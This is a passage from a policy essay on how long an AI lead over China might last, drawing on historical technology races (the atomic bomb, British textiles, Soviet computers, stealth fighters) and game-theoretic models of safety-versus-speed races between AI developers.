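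**Distillation.** Distilling a rival's model works best when its answers include each step of the reasoning, which is one reason some companies hide those steps. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the three companies' models improved. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies that distillation gains Chinese developers about six and a half months.

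A company can make distillation harder by looking for suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and limiting how many questions each may ask. It can also restrict its strongest model to a few trusted customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, but it then gives up revenue. Stopping distillation completely would be difficult, because the data consists of the same answers that ordinary customers pay for. Even so, Tao cites a CNBC report that limits on distillation, together with tighter access to Nvidia chips, could widen the gap between American and Chinese models through 2027.

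Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that never appears in a paper, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Such moves may explain some of China's progress, but probably not most of it. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found that more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

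Stricter visa rules could cause the United States to lose more know-how by sending trained people home. It would do better to encourage them to stay by offering secure immigration status and well-paid work. Employers can also limit what each person knows, though researchers who can't discuss their work with colleagues may make slower progress.

Stealing a finished model's weights would give a follower more in a day than any of the other channels. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection would copy in a little over two hours. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, so chip controls would limit how many copies the thief could run but wouldn't prevent it from using the model. The follower's lag would fall to zero on the day of the theft, but it might then grow again because the thief couldn't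 learn how to build the next model from the weights alone.

Public evidence about theft comes mainly from cases involving secrets other than model weights. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. Few thefts of weights are publicly known, but this is only mildly reassuring because a successful theft might leave little trace.

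Developers can protect weights by letting fewer people and programs reach them and by capping how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. At ten megabits a second, copying a terabyte would take more than nine days, giving the developer a much better chance of noticing. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND identified 38 ways to steal a model and thought that holding off the most capable states would take security well beyond what developers then had. Protecting weights serves both purposes of the proposal by preserving the lead and keeping a dangerous model away from people who would strip out its safeguards.

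### How a capability can spread while the leader stays ahead

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown describe how spreading knowledge affects a lead. They begin by noting that developers need less money each year to reach a given level of capability, because chips become cheaper and training methods improve. A follower can therefore eventually afford a model that only the leader could afford before. They call this the access effect.

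But the leader can use the same chips and methods with a larger budget, so it can build models more capable than any before. This is called the performance effect. Both effects come from the same improvements, so one doesn't cancel the other.

Suppose the leader can use 100 units of compute on a model, the follower can use 10, and neither budget changes. Each year, better methods triple what a unit achieves, and both developers learn them at once. A dangerous capability would take 300 units to reach with the methods of year 0. "Effective compute" in the table means the units used multiplied by the improvement in methods since year 0.

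| Year | Units needed for the capability | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 30 |
| 2 | 33 | 900 | 90 |
| 3 | 11 | 2,700 | 270 |
| 4 | 4 | 8,100 | 810 |

The leader gets the capability in year 1. The access effect is that the follower gets it too, about 25 months later, just after year 3, without spending more than it did at the start. The performance effect is that the leader by then has 3,000 units of effective compute, ten times what the capability required and still ten times what the follower has.

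DeepSeek's V3 fits this pattern. DeepSeek built a strong model with a fairly modest final training run, then published many of its methods. American developers could use those methods too, on far more chips.

In the same example, if the leader keeps its new methods secret for a year, the follower has to work with last year's methods. It then reaches the capability a year later and has a thirtieth of the leader's effective compute instead of a tenth. If export controls halve the follower's compute to 5 units, it needs about seven and a half months more. If the follower steals the leader's weights in year 1, it has the capability immediately, and neither control makes any difference.

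Faster progress shortens all these delays except the year of secrecy. At the top of Barnett's range, where methods improve 60-fold a year, a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of less than seven months. Halving the follower's compute at that rate would delay it by about two months.

Pilz, Heim and Brown also describe how the leader's advantage can shrink. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, near which ten times as much compute brings little improvement. The follower can then nearly match the leader on that task, even though its models are weaker overall. Other capabilities become dangerous at a fixed level. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is just as dangerous if a better model exists elsewhere. As long as methods keep improving, controls on chips and know-how can delay the follower from reaching that level but can't prevent it.

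## How long did earlier technological leads last, and what was done with them?

The United States had the atomic bomb for four years before any other country did. Most other leads in the weapons and space races of the Cold War were shorter, but China took about three decades to develop the jet engine it wanted for its stealth fighter. In ordinary industry, companies usually learn within about a year how a competitor's new product works. The atomic bomb, British textile machinery, Western computers and stealth aircraft are especially useful cases for thinking about AI. None of the leading governments in these four cases deliberately slowed down to make the technology safer.

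### Weapons and space races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed when different countries first reached several strategically important technologies. They included satellites, long-range missiles, the fission bomb, which splits heavy atoms, and the far more powerful fusion bomb, which joins light ones. The dates of the first successful tests or flights give these lags:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Lag | Third country |
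|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | US, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | US, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 or November 1955 | 9 or 37 months | Britain, 1957 |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 months | China, 1980 |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | France, 1965 |
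| Person in orbit | Soviet Union, April 1961 | US, February 1962 | 10 months | China, 2003 |

The Soviet fusion bomb has two dates because the 1953 device got only part of its energy from fusion and couldn't be made much larger. The Soviet Union first tested a design comparable to the American one in 1955. The lag is four times longer if measured to 1955 instead of 1953, and the same problem arises when people argue over whether one AI model "matches" another.

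In each of these races, the second country already had its own programme under way when the leader succeeded. The US Army had a rocket that could launch a satellite when Sputnik went up, so the US was able to launch its own four months later. Short lags like this mostly reflect when each side started and how hard it tried, so they are weak evidence of how long it takes to copy a technology from scratch. The third country succeeded between 5 and 42 years after the first. American and Chinese AI developers are in the position of the first two countries, since both were already building large models when the current race began.

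Bostrom compared the length of such leads with the time AI might take to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that transition took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish it before anyone else started. If it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at the same time.

These races are a poor sample for estimating a typical lead. People remember them because two powerful rivals wanted the same thing at the same time, which tends to make races close. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969 and no other country has since, largely because the Soviet Union gave up. Including the Moon landings would raise the average lead enormously. Lists of famous races also leave out technologies that nobody bothered to copy and inventions that several countries made at about the same time.

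### How quickly companies catch up

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield asked 100 American firms how fast their technical information reached competitors. Rivals typically knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop something. Detailed information about how a new product or process worked leaked out within about a year.

A company can know how a product works and still be unable to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier study in which he and his colleagues looked at 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They divided the time an imitator took, from starting research to selling its version, by the time the innovator had taken. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14.

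Imitation took 70% as long as innovation on average and cost 65% as much. If the original took five years to develop, a competitor that started from nothing on launch day would therefore be about three and a half years behind. But the time varied widely. For about half the products, the imitator needed either less than 40% of the innovator's time or more time than the innovator. Copying cost at least as much as inventing for one product in seven, often because the innovator had specialised know-how that was not in its patents. Patents gave limited protection, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

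Some of this know-how travels through conversation. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) explains that engineers often can't find what they need in publications, and that the people most likely to know it work for competing firms. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures a slower process, the time before one firm's published work cites another's, and puts the most common lag at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a firm has to use an idea and publish the result before a citation appears.

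China now lags in AI models by six or seven months, which is less than the year that information about an ordinary industrial product took to leak in 1985. Chinese developers could hardly be so close if they had waited for American secrets to leak before starting work.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States and Britain began working on an atomic bomb because they feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an Allied intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the American-led bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, continued at full speed. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left its Los Alamos laboratory the following month and is the only scientist known to have quit because the German threat had gone. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether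 the bomb would work, some because they hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and a few because they worried about their careers.

Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because of Germany, and almost none of them left once Germany was no longer a rival. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945 and dropped two on Japanese cities in August. Because the country was still at war with Japan, this is an imperfect test of whether a country slows down once its rival drops out.

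The Manhattan Project did examine one risk to the whole world, that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere (Ord, 2022). Edward Teller raised the possibility in 1942. Hans Bethe and other physicists calculated that it wouldn't happen, and the test went ahead. They were right, but a small group inside a secret project had made the judgement without outside review, and the project's formal report on the risk is dated 1946, a year after the test.

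Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the Manhattan Project, spoke of an American lead of up to twenty years. He was counting on a shortage of uranium, because the United States and Britain had secretly bought up most of the high-grade ore they knew about. But the Franck Report, which several of the project's scientists wrote in June 1945, warned that other nations might overcome the American head start in three or four years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month.

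American secrecy helped reveal the bomb project. In 1942, the young Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Moscow started a small programme soon afterwards. The bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 showed the world that a bomb was possible, and Stalin made the Soviet programme an urgent national priority. The Smyth Report, an official American history published that same month, described which methods of producing bomb material had worked, and a Soviet publisher printed a translation.

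Spies gave the Soviet Union details of the American atomic bomb. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. Information also left in wartime cargo, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb. An American officer named Jordan, who inspected cargo bound for the Soviet Union, said it contained a map of the bomb project's site at Oak Ridge and notes that mentioned uranium, heavy water and the cyclotron.

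In 1951, the US Congress's atomic energy committee estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated one to two years. By his estimate, the US nuclear monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage, so espionage shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

Even with the design, the Soviet Union needed four years from Stalin's order of August 1945 to its first test. The Manhattan Project had needed about three years after the US Army took it over. The war had devastated the Soviet Union, and its programme was short of uranium. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, recalled a colleague's estimate that uranium seized in Germany had saved about a year, which is nearly as much as Holloway's lower estimate of the time saved by all the spying. Groves was right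 that a shortage of uranium would hold the Soviet Union back, but he underestimated how much it would find in Germany, Eastern Europe and its own territory once it searched in earnest.

The United States' atomic monopoly was less useful in practice than it sounds. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the country had only 9 bombs in July 1946, 13 in July 1947 and 50 in July 1948. None was assembled, and putting one together took 39 people more than two days. The monopoly didn't stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, though it may have discouraged something worse.

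Some public figures, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic weapons, but it never did. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay Mateusz wrote at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States still had a large nuclear advantage in the 1950s and did not attack then either. He takes this as evidence that it wouldn't attack China to protect a lead in AI. If he is right, a large lead is less useful than Aschenbrenner expects, because the leader would be unwilling to attack a rival to make the lead permanent.

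The United States tried to trade its lead in atomic weapons for an agreement. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to fuel plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. No country could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and agree on controls later. It also refused to give up the veto because it expected other members to outvote it. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect.

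Each side wanted the order of inspection and disarmament that suited its own position. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have accepted inspection and stopped its programme while the Americans still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its advantage before anyone could check that others were complying. The Baruch Plan is the nearest precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal that a leader should offer its rival terms from a position of strength, and it failed even though only the United States had the bomb. Aschenbrenner could reply that Stalin expected to catch up within a few years and that a rival with no such hope might accept. That would require a much more secure lead than the United States had in 1946, or has in AI now.

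The history of the fusion bomb partly supports the idea of a cautious leader. American work on it was slow while the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, partly because the early designs didn't work and partly because few people were assigned to it. Two months after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, a government committee of scientists under Robert Oppenheimer, the former head of Los Alamos, advised against a crash programme. President Truman overruled them in January 1950, and the United States tested a fusion device less than three years later. Losing the monopoly increased the pressure to hurry, but the earlier slowness was not a deliberate pause, and the government did not use the time to secure an agreement or limit its own work.

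In 1960, long after its nuclear monopoly ended, the United States still had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. By then each could do catastrophic damage to the other, so the larger stockpile didn't restore the safety Americans had in 1948. Similarly, if an AI capability becomes dangerous at a fixed level, a country with a more advanced system would still be in danger once a rival reached that level.

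### Britain's bans on emigrating artisans and exported machines

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its manufacturing skills at home. From 1719, the law punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and by 1750 the fine had reached £500 per worker. Parliament later banned exports of textile machines, tools and plans. It let artisans leave freely from 1824 and lifted the last bans on machinery in 1843. *Damming the Flood* (1977), by the historian David Jeremy, traces the attempts to enforce these laws.

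The most famous failure of Britain's controls on textile technology involved Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning frame, patented in 1769. In 1789 he sailed to America without revealing his trade. Customs officers could search his ship for machine parts, but they had little chance of detecting what he knew. The merchant Moses Brown had already bought spinning machines in Rhode Island, built from descriptions of Arkwright's, but nobody could get them to work well. Slater rebuilt them, largely from memory, and a mill was running by the end of 1790, some 20 years after Arkwright's patent.

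The ban on exporting machines also created competitors. William Cockerill, an English mechanic, began building wool-processing machines in what is now Belgium in 1799, and his family's firm became one of the largest engineering companies in Europe. British machine makers complained that the law was making them lose foreign markets to such rivals. British cotton manufacturers wanted to keep the ban because it denied foreign mills the best equipment. Nvidia and supporters of chip export controls are having a very similar argument today.

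Britain nevertheless remained the world's largest cotton manufacturer for most of the nineteenth century. The bans may have contributed, but Britain also had cheap coal, large markets and thousands of mechanics who kept improving the machines. A skilled emigrant could take his knowledge of existing machines abroad, but not the improvements his former colleagues made after he left. Neither Britain nor the United States used the lead to proceed more cautiously. The early mills were notoriously dangerous, and Britain didn't appoint effective factory inspectors until 1833, more than 60 years after Arkwright's patent.

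### Western computers and the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. It had no treaty and made decisions unanimously. Its control lists included advanced computers, electronics and machine tools.

The Soviet Union had built respectable computers of its own, but in the late 1960s its government chose to copy IBM's System/360, partly to use the large amount of software written for it. IBM had started delivering these computers in 1965, and the first Soviet-bloc versions appeared in 1972. By then IBM had moved on to its next series, which the Soviet bloc matched only in the late 1970s. The lag remained about seven years because the Soviet bloc waited for each new IBM design before copying it.

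Soviet agencies often got round the export controls. They used front companies, and in 1983 Swedish and West German customs seized American VAX computers on their way east. The Soviet Union also learned from the John Walker spy ring how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers. This information was of little use at first because, as *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains, no Soviet milling machine was accurate enough to make the propellers. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union suitable machines and controllers under false export papers, so two companies in allied countries were enough to defeat the control.

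CoCom's controls worked worst on products that many companies could make. By the late 1980s, manufacturers in Asian countries outside CoCom were selling personal computers comparable to controlled American ones. In 1989, the US government removed its controls on one common type of personal computer because buyers could get it elsewhere.

Nobody can say with much confidence how much of the Soviet lag was due to CoCom. Soviet factories also had weak incentives to improve quality, and managers had little reason to adopt new methods that might disrupt production. The stem cell studies could use another field of biology for comparison, but we can't observe how the Soviet Union would have done if it could have bought computers freely. The lag is consistent with the controls having worked, but central planning might have produced much the same result without them.

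The United States used its advantage in electronics to make better weapons. In the 1970s, the Defense Department decided to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces with precision-guided weapons, better sensors and stealth aircraft.

### Battleships, stealth fighters and jet engines

Stealth aircraft are one of the best examples of a long lead. Gilli and Gilli compare China's attempt to copy them with Germany's imitation of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 that made earlier ones obsolete. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876 and had only a little over a decade of experience building advanced ones, but it matched *Dreadnought* within three to five years. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.3% of German shells hit their targets, compared with 2.45% of British ones.

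The United States put the F-22 stealth fighter into service in 2005. China had started work on a similar aircraft in the late 1990s and had far more help than Germany had. Its hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of stealth fighters, and it obtained the wreck of an American F-117 that had crashed in Serbia. It could also buy Russian engines and study them. China's J-20 entered service in 2017. In 2019, Gilli and Gilli judged it still inferior to the F-22, mainly because of its engines, even though China had spent about $22 billion on engines for combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015.

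Their explanation is that weapons have become much more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. Much of the necessary skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and can't fully write it down. It is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, so a single defector could reveal only a small part of what the group knew.

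Even a technology's original maker can lose the knowledge needed to produce it. In the 1990s, the US Navy needed more of a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, but most of the people who had made it in the 1980s had left and few records remained. Reproducing it took about ten years. The Gillis put the cost at $69 million in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) and at more than $90 million in their longer article.

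China has since made progress with its engines. It began work on the WS-15, the engine designed for the J-20, in the early 1990s, according to Army Recognition's *China's J-20 stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines*. 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* reports that J-20s with this engine are entering service in 2026, 21 years after the F-22 did, and that the engine's reliability is still unproven. Only five countries have ever produced engines for combat jets, according to EurAsian Times' *China's J-20 "Fat-Neck" Closes Gap with F-35*. The Gillis were therefore right that espionage did not let China catch up quickly, but even this unusually durable lead is ending.

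Stealth fighters may also be an extreme case. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that much of the military technology that spreads between countries, such as cruise missiles, is considerably easier to master. Jet engines were once easier to copy, too. In 1946, the British government let Rolls-Royce sell its Nene engine to the Soviet Union. The MiG-15 fighter first flew with a Nene in December 1947, and Soviet copies of the engine powered later MiG-15s. This fits the Gillis' claim that military technology has become harder to copy because it has grown more complex, but it also shows how much a follower gains when the leader sells it a working example.

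### Did inventing a technology first bring economic leadership?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic leadership depends less on inventing a new technology than on using it widely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies three industrial revolutions and concentrates on general-purpose technologies, which improve many industries. These technologies usually take decades to raise productivity across an economy, because businesses have to reorganise around them and train people to use them.

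In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. The United States stayed ahead, which Ding attributes to its wider use of computers across the economy.

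Three cases are too few to settle the matter, and the United States had other advantages, including its size and natural resources. But if Ding is right, a country could give up a few months at the frontier of AI without losing its economic position, as long as its businesses kept adopting the models already available. Caution would then do less economic damage than people who talk of a winner-takes-all race suppose. His argument is less reassuring about military power or dangerous capabilities, because a few copies of one model might do great harm long before the technology has spread through an economy.

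### Where the comparison with AI fails

The same few factors lengthened or shortened most of these leads, and they apply to AI to different degrees.

| Factor | Historical example | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce equipment lengthened the lead | Uranium, precise milling machines | Yes for training, much less for running a finished model |
| Tacit skill lengthened it | Textile mechanics, jet engines | Strongly for chip-making, only partly for models |
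| Few suppliers lengthened it | Combat jet engines | Yes for chip-making equipment, no for good models |
| Theft shortened it | The Soviet atomic bomb | Yes, and a stolen model is ready to use |
| Moving people shortened it | Samuel Slater | Yes, though less for a rival that trains its own experts |
| Proof that it could be done shortened it | Hiroshima | Yes, with every public release |

The history is most encouraging for controls on chip-making equipment. Like a jet engine, an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine contains many very precise parts and depends on skills that a company has built up over decades, so blueprints alone would probably not let China build one quickly. A shortage of uranium ore was easier to overcome, because a country could dig for more. But China's engine programme suggests that a determined country eventually succeeds, and China has more reason to solve its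 chip problem than its engine problem, since civilian industries need chips as well.

Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. A spy who stole the design of the F-22 still had to build an aircraft, and Fuchs's description of the bomb was useless without plutonium. None of the earlier technologies was both as hard to create and as easy to reproduce as an AI model.

Tacit skill also protects a lead less when the follower already has most of it. The Gillis observe in The Washington Post that stolen information helps most when a country is "almost there," with only one or a few problems left to solve. China was far from that point when it began copying stealth fighters, but its AI developers train models within months of the American frontier. A single leaked method could therefore help them much more than a terabyte of engine drawings helped an inexperienced manufacturer.

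The leader in AI also reveals more by selling its product than the United States did by bombing Hiroshima. Competitors can distil an AI model by training their own models on its outputs. The bombing proved that an atomic bomb was possible but didn't reveal how to build one. The Manhattan Project had no customers, so it never had to choose between secrecy and revenue.

Ord advises readers to treat the history of the atomic bomb as a similar case that can inform their thinking about AI, not as a prediction of how AI will develop. One large difference is that no bomb, loom or jet engine could help design its successor. Aschenbrenner expects AI to do this in an intelligence explosion, which could turn a lead of a few months into a very large capability gap. But a rival that stole such a system would also gain its ability to do AI research.

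## Does competition undo a careful leader's caution?

In most formal models of an AI race, a close rival pushes a careful leader into taking risks, and a wide enough lead lets it stay careful. The lead has to be over every serious rival, including companies in the same country. A middling lead can be worse than a small one, because a follower that is losing but still has a chance may gamble. Nobody has tested these models against a real AI race, so they are better for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting the size of the danger.

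### A race between two countries

The best-known model appears in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each competitor starts with a fixed capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 to 1. This effort slows a competitor down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety effort. The fastest competitor builds the AI. The chance that this AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety effort, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of disaster.

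Each competitor values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose country A leads country B by 0.2, both know this, and enmity is 0.8, so B values a safe victory by A at 0.2. If A chose full safety, B could overtake it with any safety effort below 0.8. Winning with an effort just under 0.8 would be worth almost 0.8 to B, compared with 0.2 for letting A win. A therefore has to reduce its safety effort until B no longer gains by undercutting it. If A's effort is s, winning is worth just under s − 0.2 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.2 × s. These are equal when s is 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster.

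The general formula for the most careful A can be without tempting B to overtake it is

highest safety effort = lead / enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

| A's lead | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.8 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% |

These are the lowest risks A can reach, but it may end up taking larger ones. With a lead of 0.8, A can choose full safety even against a bitter rival, because B could overtake it only by accepting a disaster risk of more than 80%. Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling its lead.

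The leader in Armstrong and his colleagues' model, A, is careful when it is far ahead because they gave it no reason to hurry except competition. It isn't impatient for profit, and it knows exactly how dangerous haste is. The governments that led in earlier technologies had plenty of other reasons to hurry. A wide lead lets A be cautious, but its wish to be cautious is an assumption of the model.

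### When the faster side might lose

In the 2016 model, even the tiniest advantage in speed guarantees victory. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, make the faster side only more likely to win. How much more likely depends on the race's decisiveness, m. In the standard version of this formula, the faster side's chance of winning is

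1 / (1 + e^(−m × speed gap))

A higher m makes the race more decisive. With a speed gap of 0.2, the faster side wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 88% if m is 10 and almost always if m is 100. Emery and his colleagues find that more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones under most of the conditions they study, because cutting corners has more effect on who wins.

The dispute over whether the AI race has a finish line is therefore partly a dispute about safety. Both sides have strong reasons to cut corners if a small lead in superintelligence could decide everything, as Aschenbrenner believes, but less to gain from it if leads are temporary and losing is bearable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a separate quantity, W, so that a country that loses safely still gets 1 − W. When W is small, even a selfish country may prefer a moratorium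 to the risks of racing.

Learning a rival's position can raise or lower the risk. In the two-country example, A can choose full safety if the lead is known to be 0.8, but the risk rises to 75% if the lead is known to be only 0.2. Armstrong and his colleagues found that when competitors are hostile enough, making everyone's capability public makes the race more dangerous overall. Emery and colleagues found that this holds only when the race is very decisive. In a less decisive race, competitors that learn they are far apart put more effort into safety, since cutting corners is unlikely to change who wins, and only close competitors keep taking large risks. Competitors that know their own capability but not their rival's can't rule out a close race, so they keep taking risks.

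Accurate public measurements of the American lead may therefore do some good, while leaderboards that wrongly show a near tie could encourage haste. But learning that it is ahead doesn't always slow a leader down, as the Manhattan Project showed.

Emery and his colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They model overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety efforts. If the winner's effort counts for 80% and the loser's for 20%, a perfectly careful winner and a completely careless loser produce a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. They find that, for plausible weights, risk rises as the loser's share grows, because losers tend to be the less capable competitors that cut corners to keep up, and every competitor is tempted to rely on the others' safety work. A lead can give the leader time to make its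 own systems safe, but the follower's systems could still cause a disaster.

### Followers that gamble

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study a race in which two states gradually learn more about a technology and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. If it deploys, it can choose the most capable version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. Deploying the more capable version improves a state's chances of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival too.

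They find that a wide gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when the rivals are only moderately hostile, or when the follower is too far behind to have much chance even if it cuts corners. In those cases, the follower holds back unless it catches up. Between bitter rivals, a fairly capable follower that is losing will deploy dangerous AI rather than accept defeat, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

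A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. The follower can be careful or gamble with a 40% chance of disaster. It values winning at 1, disaster at 0, and a safe win by the leader at 0.1 if the two are bitter rivals or 0.7 if they are mild ones.

| Follower's position | Chance of winning if careful | Chance of winning if it gambles | Bitter rivals: careful / gamble | Mild rivals: careful / gamble |
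|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 50% | 50% | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.85 / 0.57 |
| Somewhat behind | 10% | 40% | 0.19 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.54 |
| Far behind | 0% | 2% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.43 |

The last two columns show how much each choice is worth to the follower on average. Only the bitter rival that is somewhat behind does better by gambling. A level rival can win without gambling, and one far behind would probably lose even if it gambled.

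This complicates the case for export controls and other ways of extending a lead. China is only months behind, so it is closer to the middle row than to the bottom one. Controls that lengthened the American lead could push China towards giving up on the frontier. But they might first make a gamble more attractive, especially if they also increased enmity between the two countries, which is the only factor in the model that never reduces the risk.

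Stafford and colleagues also find that better safety methods can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a version of the technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and neither state deploys it. If research cuts that chance to 20% and one state then deploys it, the shared risk from that version rises from zero to 20%. More research might cut the risk to 5%, and beyond some point every improvement helps. That point comes sooner between bitter rivals, because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

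### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Competitors can race even though all of them expect to lose by it. Suppose two companies would each earn 50 if both were careful. If only one races, it takes 80 of the 100 available but creates a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both race, they split the 100 equally and the chance of disaster is 40%. These are the average earnings:

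| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 50 | 16 |
| Company races | 64 | 30 |

Racing pays better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and earn 30 instead of 50. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn study races of this sort in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.)

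The companies in this example choose once and can't respond to each other, but real companies can watch their rivals and adjust. This makes restraint easier if they can see well enough what their rivals are doing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. In the model, disaster becomes more likely as the technology advances, and the danger ends once both companies have stopped.

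In this model, a company keeps advancing as long as the extra profit outweighs the extra danger. In one of the economists' examples, the danger starts at 0.2 and grows by about half with each unit of progress. Their formulas imply that a company whose rival never left the start would stop after about 1.9 units. Two companies that can see each other stop will go at least that far, but no further than about 3.5 units, where the danger is nearly twice as high as at 1.9. Competition makes them go further than a monopolist would, but only up to the point where each company knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too.

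If companies are slow to notice when a rival stops, the limit may no longer hold. A company that stops unseen loses customers to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If that takes long enough, neither company gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster can become a stable outcome, although there are also stable outcomes in which both stop. If detection is fast enough, both always stop eventually, and they overshoot the limit by less on average as the delay shrinks, roughly in proportion.

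The outcome also depends on how much each company trusts its rival to stop. If each thinks the other will probably never stop, they race to disaster. With moderate trust, they could either stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust two sensible companies are very unlikely to race forever. Detecting sooner that a rival has stopped can make things worse when trust is moderate, because each company becomes more willing to wait for that proof before stopping itself.

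A month later, Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) let the companies pause and restart. Safety knowledge now advances at its own steady pace, and the danger depends on how far the best AI model is ahead of that knowledge. Suppose profits would grow by 20% a year if both companies raced and by 10% if both kept to the pace of safety research. Racing then adds 10 percentage points of growth, so both companies are worse off racing if that creates a risk of disaster equivalent to more than 10% a year.

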